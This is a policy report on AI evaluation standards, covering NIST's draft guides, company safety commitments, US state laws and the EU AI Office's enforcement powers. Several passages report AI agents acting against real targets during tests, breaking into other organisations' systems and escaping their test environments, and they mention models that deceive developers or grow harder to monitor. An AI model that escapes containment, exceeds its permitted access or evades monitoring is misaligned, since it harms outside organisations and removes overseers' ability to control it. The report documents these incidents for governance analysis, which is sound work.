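On 24 November 2026 the centre requested comments on a draft guide to measuring *uplift*, the difference an AI system makes to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives the draft's number as SP 2400-801 and the comment deadline as 22 February 2027. Automated benchmarks handle uplift badly because it depends on a person working with the model.

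In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that measure AI's effects on human performance compared with the status quo. Such studies are usually randomised controlled trials, like those used to test new drugs. A safety researcher may use one to find out whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen, while an economist may want to know whether it helps an accountant work faster. NIST has listed studies of AI-driven productivity in the centre's work programme.

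Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work. She recruits 100 volunteers and randomly assigns them to two groups of 50. The first group may use only a search engine, and the second may also use the model. Everyone attempts the same harmless procedure, which requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. Ten people (20%) succeed in the first group, and 16 (32%) succeed in the second.

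The measured uplift is 12 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 29 points. The model might have made no difference, or it might have more than doubled the success rate. To narrow the margin to five points either way, the evaluator would need about 580 people per group, all of whom would need laboratory time and supervision.

She also has to make several choices that could change the result. If she lets the first group use last year's chatbot as well as a search engine, the measured uplift will probably shrink, even though the new model's capabilities are the same. Trained biologists may gain more from a model than beginners because they can spot its mistakes, or less because they already know what it would tell them. She also has to decide whether to leave the model's filters on. And if the trial takes months, the developer may have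 replaced the model before it ends. Paskov and colleagues describe the methods behind uplift studies as well established, but think there has been too little examination of how they fit the peculiarities of frontier AI.

Guidance can be useful before researchers settle these questions, because it can at least get evaluators to report who took part, what the comparison group was allowed to use and how uncertain the result is. SP 2400-801 would have to go through the following steps to become an ISO/IEC standard.

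| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| NIST publishes a first draft | Done on 24 November 2026 |
| The comment period ends | Due on 22 February 2027 |
| NIST publishes a final guide | Not yet, and AI 800-1 seems never to have got this far |
| NIST or someone else offers the text to INCITS/AI | Hypothetical |
| INCITS/AI supports it and the United States proposes it to SC 42 | Hypothetical |
| SC 42's members approve the project in a 12-week ballot | Hypothetical |
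| A working group redrafts the text, and national bodies comment and vote | Hypothetical |
| ISO and IEC publish the standard | Hypothetical |

If NIST finished the guide in August 2027 and submitted it immediately, SC 42 could approve the project around the end of that year. On the usual three-year plan, the standard would appear around the beginning of 2031. The committee could save time by publishing a Technical Specification instead. Either document would be public, so it could describe the design of a trial but not the sensitive questions needed for a trial about weapons. Evaluators would still have to get those questions from a government or a trusted laboratory.

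### Zero drafts

NIST has a procedure for getting texts into SC 42. In March 2025 it began a pilot of *zero drafts*, detailed drafts of a standard that it prepares before any standards body has started a project on the subject. NIST says it did so because people had repeatedly told it that AI standards were needed quickly and that the process should include many kinds of experts who do not normally take part. These aims conflict, because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST tries to reconcile them by consulting first and then giving the committee a nearly complete text.

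NIST receives comments by email, through listening sessions that outside groups organise, and through its AI consortium, which has more than 290 member organisations. A small charity can therefore influence NIST's text without paying for a seat on a standards committee and sending someone to years of meetings. The committee can still rewrite the text after receiving it, probably without the charity present.

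According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation for ANSI, NIST initially offered four topics and chose two: the public documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing. The other two were technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks, and common terms for the parts of AI systems.

The documentation draft, AI 300-1, by Amironesei and Dunietz, came out in July 2026. It provides templates that list what a developer should publish about a model or dataset, with advice on how to produce the information and keep it current. It uses ISO's vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Companies don't have to claim conformance, but those that do must meet every "shall". AI 300-1 also discusses conflicts between the aims of good documentation. For example, detailed evaluation results help a customer decide whether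 a model suits a purpose, but they can also help an attacker.

The draft's definition of a model leaves a large gap for safety. It includes the model's architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training produces, but not the separate filters that check its answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ mainly in their safeguards, so the template would not cover much of what distinguishes them. NIST left out whole systems because it considers the practices for documenting them less mature, and it has asked reviewers whether the scope should be wider.

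The testing draft has moved more slowly. NIST (2025) published an outline and took comments until 12 September 2025, and on 30 July 2026 its website still listed only the outline. The agency plans an overarching framework that works with current and future ISO/IEC testing standards. The framework will help organisations decide what to test and why, but will not focus on particular methods. NIST intends this draft for INCITS/AI as well.

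After sixteen months, the pilot had produced one full first draft and one outline. Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September 2026, and ANSI (2026) expects NIST to revise the text before submitting it to a standards developer. No submission has been reported yet. Sixteen months is almost half the time that ISO committees plan for an entire standard, so the pilot will speed up standardization only if SC 42 then finishes much faster than usual.

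Businesses have generally supported common documentation. Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, commenting on the outline of the documentation draft, asked for strong standards "grounded in operational realities". According to Amironesei and Dunietz, industry in particular told NIST that common documentation would save writers and readers time and effort. A company that receives a different questionnaire from every customer has reason to want a single template.

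### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026 the centre started a separate programme for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

1. helping industry develop standards for agents, and promoting American leadership in international standards bodies;
2. supporting open-source protocols, the shared technical rules that let agents work with other software and with each other;
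3. research on the security of agents and on how to establish their identity.

When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person authorised the payment. A common protocol would let any bank check this the same way. Without one, each agent company might need a separate arrangement with every bank, which would favour the biggest companies.

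So far, the initiative has consisted mainly of consultation. A request for information on agent security closed on 9 March and drew about 400 responses. NIST also took comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation until 2 April, and it planned listening sessions from April onwards about what prevents particular industries from using agents. At the end of March, the centre had not yet published its guidelines on agent security. No standard is known to have resulted from any of the three pillars, though the initiative is only nine months old.

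In autumn 2026, NIST announced the centre's key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Such incidents had become an urgent problem that summer, and several developers and the British institute had discovered that agents in their tests had acted against real targets. NIST can publish such guidance within months of an accident because it does not need anyone else's vote. The centre also works with other governments outside the standards bodies. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a list of testing practices from the international network of institutes.

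### The published standards and who shaped them

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for companies that make or use AI. It specifies a *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to supervise its own work. It resembles ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company already certified to those standards can extend its existing procedures. An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

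Other standards and specifications concern testing, though most of them suit older or narrower systems better than frontier models.

| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | Measuring how well a machine-learning system sorts items into categories |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Using mathematical methods to assess how neural networks cope with altered inputs |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) | An overview of how to test AI systems |

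None of them explains how to test whether a chatbot helps with a biological weapon or whether an agent will attack a system it was told to leave alone.

The institutes cannot have shaped ISO/IEC 42001, because the first two appeared a month before its publication, after the committee had finished the technical work. The 2022 and 2023 documents on classification and neural networks were also too early. The 2025 overview is recent enough for an institute to have influenced it, but no public document traces any of its text to one.

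NIST staff more broadly have taken part in AI standards work for years, but ISO does not publish who wrote which paragraph, so outsiders cannot measure their influence. The borrowing that can be documented went from ISO to NIST. NIST adapted the definitions of risk and of an AI system in its Risk Management Framework partly from ISO texts, and Amironesei and Dunietz take their definitions of an AI system and an AI model from ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's standard on terminology. NIST also offers a crosswalk, a table that matches its framework with ISO/IEC 42001. The table helps companies that use both, but it shows only that the two texts overlap.

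NIST has begun to consider how to judge the effects of standards work. In January 2026 it published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report it had commissioned from an outside economist. The clearest case so far of government advice on AI becoming a formal standard is the British cyber security code, which a ministry wrote and ETSI adopted. If the documentation draft passes SC 42, the United States will have a comparable example. The credit would go to NIST as a whole, since the draft's cover does not name the centre.

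### Are the methods ready?

Standardising an immature method can entrench bad practice. Companies train staff and buy software to follow a standard, and auditors learn to check for it, so all of them have a reason to resist changes. Bad practice persisted even with a guide that NIST could correct without a ballot. In the early 2000s, NIST advised organisations to require complicated passwords and make people change them regularly. Many users responded with predictable passwords that they altered by one character. NIST dropped the advice about regular changes in 2017, and the guide's author said publicly that he regretted much of what he had written, but many employers kept the rule for years.

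NIST's account of AI testing supports the objection. The agency wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In a list of open questions about measurement, it acknowledged that some published benchmark results lack error bars and that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline. When agents can also cheat on a test, a standard that specified it in detail might require companies to keep producing misleading scores until the next revision, typically five years later.

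One argument for issuing guidance before researchers agree is that people have to make decisions now. Smith reports that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to decide which AI systems to buy and deploy, particularly when they lack time or money for anything better. A court that hears a negligence claim next year will probably look at whatever guidance exists. If there is none, a developer can choose its own test and defend the choice as reasonable. Even a mediocre common method would make such choices visible, because a company that departed from it would have to explain why.

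This reply argues persuasively that a reference is needed, but it does not show that the reference has to be an ISO/IEC standard. A court or a buyer can use a NIST guide just as well, and NIST can replace it within a year. NIST has also been somewhat cautious with the zero drafts. It looks for topics "mature enough for standardization" and has started with documentation and a general framework, leaving out specific tests.

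The harm from setting a standard too early also depends on what the standard requires. A requirement to report the number of participants in an uplift study, the tools available to the comparison group and the margin of error will still make sense when models are far more capable, but a fixed list of test questions or a minimum score will not. Under reporting rules, a company can fully document a bad test and still claim conformity, but readers can then see that the test was bad, which they often cannot do now.

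One way to judge when a testing method is ready would be to have two laboratories independently apply the same written method to the same model and compare their results. The American and British institutes already have the access to do this with unreleased models, and anyone could do it with open-weight ones. This would cost little for an automated benchmark, but for uplift it would mean paying for two large trials, and the developer might replace the model before either was finished.

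## Company commitments and the US state laws that cite standards

Before the US centre existed, the largest AI developers promised the White House that they would test their models and publish the results. The promises were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. Some states have since made parts of those promises compulsory, and others have offered legal protection to firms that follow NIST or ISO documents.

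### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The tests were to cover risks including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias. The administration's fact sheet, which appears in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), added that independent experts would do part of the testing before release.

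The companies also agreed to publish a report on every significant new model, covering the model's limitations, safety evaluations and adversarial test results. They promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to join a forum for developing shared standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

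These promises were hard to check. On the day they were announced, the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of them called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology. The text sets no deadline for the reports. The original version also covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, so a company could have released a slightly weaker model with no obligation to the public.

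### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The original signatories included firms from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

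Such a framework sets thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explains what the company will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Unlike the White House text, which covered testing a model and reporting on it, the Seoul text called for companies to decide in advance which results would stop a release.

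The Seoul commitments are less strict about outside testing. Companies should consider results from their home governments and independent evaluators "as appropriate", and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. They also promised to contribute to international standards and take them into account. Signatories may change their approach later, as long as they publish their reasons.

### Scoring the promises

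*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of the items and settled the rest by discussion.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits its company-by-company results.

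Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, for example, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with governments, because of their 2024 agreements with the US institute. These agreements gave outsiders something definite to verify, unlike most of the commitments.

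The simplest test of compliance with the Seoul commitments is whether a company published its framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had. Comparing the list of signatories with the list of those that had published frameworks shows that the other five without one were IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Mistral and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute.

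*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. AI is a young industry, so low scores against these criteria were almost inevitable, and the best existing practice among AI companies is a more useful benchmark. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

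The most recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul. Five of these (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks, but Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had not, sixteen months after the deadline. The grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for Mistral and DeepSeek.

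The index's overall grades warrant more caution than its record of what each company has published. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether people at a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company can lose marks on that indicator for disagreeing with the institute, whatever its safety practices.

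### What public documents can prove

A published framework proves that a company made a promise and when, and anyone can check whether the promise is specific. It is much weaker evidence of what the company's staff did. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, but most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company could have guarded its model weights well without publishing how, since the details might help a thief.

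The index could also overstate compliance. It describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but its evidence is Anthropic's answer to a survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

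Scores also cannot show whether the commitments caused the behaviour. Every company in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what its models could do, but such reports also serve as advertising. Companies that signed first scored higher on average, but the researchers suspect that their existing practices already fit the commitments. Measuring the effect of signing would require comparing each company's practices before and after, and much of the evidence for that is private.

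### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's safety. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April.

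In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined its models.

The wording of the Seoul commitments favours Google. Companies promised "public transparency" about how they assess risks, but set no date for reporting on each model and kept an exception for sensitive commercial information. The White House commitments are less favourable to Google. In them, companies promised reports on all significant "public releases" within scope, and people outside Google could use this model, whatever Google called it. But these commitments set no deadline either, so Google could argue that a late report still kept the promise. The delay still mattered, because for three weeks users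 and outside researchers had to take the company's word that its tests had gone well.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

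The argument has some force, because one company's pause does not stop the others. But the old pledge was useful because it did not depend on what competitors did. Under the new version, Anthropic has the least reason to stop when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most likely to cut corners. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Two months before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies that measure risk against their competitors could all lower their standards together.

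The new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise companies made at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. But the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and checked each change against the company's own account of it. Of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's revision, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and the rest were additions. Anthropic's announcement discussed the looser commitments at length but did not identify 27 of the changes even in general terms, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

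Across all seven companies, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less likely to clearly identify changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened them. Zhu relied on Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person classified the changes independently. The models' labels often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the totals for silent changes are approximate. The labels matched much better on whether a change had weakened a commitment.

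### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. A delay like Google's would be much harder to defend today, because the company would have to argue that it had opened the model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it, which the law does not count as deployment.

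The framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This gives ISO texts and perhaps NIST guides a modest role in the law, because the clause names no document and requires no particular result. A developer could claim to have met it by describing a thorough use of ISO/IEC 42001 or by writing two vague sentences about "relevant standards", though the attorney general could challenge the vague description.

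Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model, but the company skips the test to meet a launch date. Under the Seoul commitments, it would face criticism if anyone found out. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and phrases such as "may consider" will make violations difficult to prove.

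It would be easier for the company to delete the promise before the launch, then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, because the law requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company decide most of its contents.

SB 53 does impose one duty that a company cannot rewrite, which is to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the limit is 24 hours. Such incidents include a model causing death or injury after escaping control, or deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The duty fills a gap, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

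New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but allows only 72 hours for an ordinary incident report. WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, from October 2026, reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that developers must register from November. Engineers may need weeks to understand an incident, so the first reports will probably contain a good deal of guesswork.

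Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. If a company's commitment leaves every decision to management, even a good auditor cannot find a breach of it.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some injury claims. Developers who want that defence may look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their names and take reports of misconduct. A public register makes it easier to notice an auditor who approves everything.

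### Following a standard as a defence

Texas and Colorado instead passed laws that gave a legal defence to companies that follow the standards they cite. Neither state required companies to adopt those standards to sell a product.

| | Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Colorado, AI Act as passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct at issue | Building or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or self-harm | Failing to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters |
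| Texts behind the defence | The latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or another recognised risk framework | The latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent |
| What else the company needs | To have found the violation itself, for instance through an internal review | To have found and cured the violation |

The Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026. In August 2025, before any company could use the defence, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its act from February to June 2026.

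This method rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes. Without a defence, a firm that tests its hiring software for bias creates evidence that an opponent can use against it, so it may decide not to test. But NIST's framework has no passing score, so compliance is hard to prove or disprove. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has something definite to show a court.

Both legislatures cited the latest version of the NIST text, so any revision by NIST changes what the defence requires. The White House has instructed the agency to remove the references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. If it does, a company accused of discrimination under an act like Colorado's could defend itself by following a text that contains less about discrimination than the one legislators read in 2024.

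### Attempts at a federal override

Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he criticised Colorado's law by name. He also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

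An executive order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but only Congress or a court can set aside a state statute. The order may still have discouraged legislators, particularly in states that need the broadband grants. The companies mainly complain that 50 different laws would be costly to follow. This objection is weak against the New York law, which largely follows California's, but stronger against the spread of different audit and liability rules.

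### Does voluntary practice prepare law or delay it?

In 2023, supporters of voluntary practice expected it to lead to law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them only until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, welcomed the commitments in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) on the condition that they lead to binding regulation.

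California provides the best evidence that they can. In SB 53's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, legislators wrote that major developers had made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all reported consistently enough. Nine of the 12 frameworks that METR compared already had a capability threshold, so legislators did not have to invent the idea. The law also required leading companies to do something they were mostly doing already, which made it harder for them to call it unworkable. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

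The evidence that voluntary commitments delayed binding law is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, a later bill by the same senator, left the audits out. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, two years later than the one Newsom rejected. However, his main stated objection was that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the veto does not show that voluntary promises took the place of law. The federal record is better evidence of delay. More than three years after the first commitments, the White House was still collecting voluntary signatures, this time for its September 2026 accord. If Congress overrode the state laws and left companies with only the accord, voluntary practice would have replaced binding rules.

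Companies' promises have been getting weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. This also affects the state laws, because SB 53 enforces whatever a company currently promises. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a framework and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort and would make weakened commitments visible, but it would not prevent companies from weakening them.

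To prevent one, legislators would have to write minimum safeguards or a maximum level of risk into the statute. They would find little to copy in companies' voluntary practices. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most of the companies used words such as "severe" that nobody can measure.

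## The EU AI Office: a code of practice backed by law

The EU AI Office represents the European Union among the AI safety institutes, but it also regulates the companies whose models it studies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model whether or not the developer agrees, and start a process that may lead to a fine. The British institute and the US centre have none of these powers, though both had been testing unreleased models for well over a year before the Office could require access to one.

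### A regulator among institutes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it in its digital department, DG CONNECT. The Office has no legal personality, so the Commission takes the formal decisions. The Office's main task has a firmer legal basis than those of the British and American bodies, because Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. A future Commission could reorganise the Office, but removing the task would require new legislation.

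According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the Commission designed the Office around the AI Act and only later gave it the duties of a safety institute, when the network of institutes formed. The Office started with €46.5 million from existing budgets. In 2024, the think tank suggested that the Office might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave the study of risks to a new scientific body.

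The first year supported that advice. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two bodies in March 2025, when the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the Office had evaluated none. The Office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. It announced one, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, only days before its enforcement powers began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

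By mid-2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff and does not supervise companies.

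The Office therefore relies on outsiders for much of its testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance in six lots. Four covered specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The other two covered wider social risks and a software interface for testing agents. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Such experts are hard to find because many of the people who can test a frontier model already do so under contract to a developer.

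A Scientific Panel of 60 experts, most of them academics, advises the Office. The panel may include no more than three nationals of any country. It can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had planned to rely on such alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But at the end of that year the Commission was still describing the panel's first meeting as recent, so the experts cannot have done much to make up for the missing powers.

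### A year of duties without enforcement

Legal duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu. During that year the Commission relied on providers' goodwill, as the British did, but received less of it than they did.

In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for access. He also gave no details of how it would keep a powerful hacking model secure. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

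The episode suggests that a company's willingness to share a model depends partly on whether it trusts the recipient's technical ability and security. A law can compel a company to share a model, but it does not give the recipient that technical ability. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

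### The powers, step by step

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

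The Commission can enforce these duties as follows.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check compliance | A deadline for documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access by the Commission or its experts, possibly including source code |
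| Corrective measures (Article 93) | To secure compliance, or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found | Changes to its practices, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | For an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The limit is €15 million only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

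A company that complies with the safety rules can still incur the maximum fine for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They are not a licensing system, because a developer can put a model on the market without asking the Commission, which must then build a case against it. Article 93 also uses the word "requesting" for having a company withdraw a model, though the company risks a fine if it does not comply.

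Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened under earlier EU rules on data protection and network security. He says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a one-off penalty.

The public has only a small part in this. The Office's complaint tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and people who work with a developer can report it anonymously. Neither channel is open to a hospital patient or a voter who suspects that a model is unsafe.

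### The first requests for information

The Office first used its new powers three weeks after they began, when it sent requests for information to general-purpose AI providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's account dates them to 29 August. The later date is probably when they became public, because Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

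One set of requests concerned safety: how companies secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor use after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Commission did not name the recipients. The requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading because a company that fails to answer can be fined. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

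Most public attention since then has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

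The Commission asked a second round of questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

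On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Office has not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model, a restriction or a fine.

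Formal proceedings would also anger the American government. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and the US centre's charter includes guarding against burdensome foreign rules. The Commission does not always back down, and in July it fined Google €890 million under another digital law. But an AI company could respond to proceedings by releasing its next model later in Europe or not at all, and the EU has no frontier developer of comparable strength.

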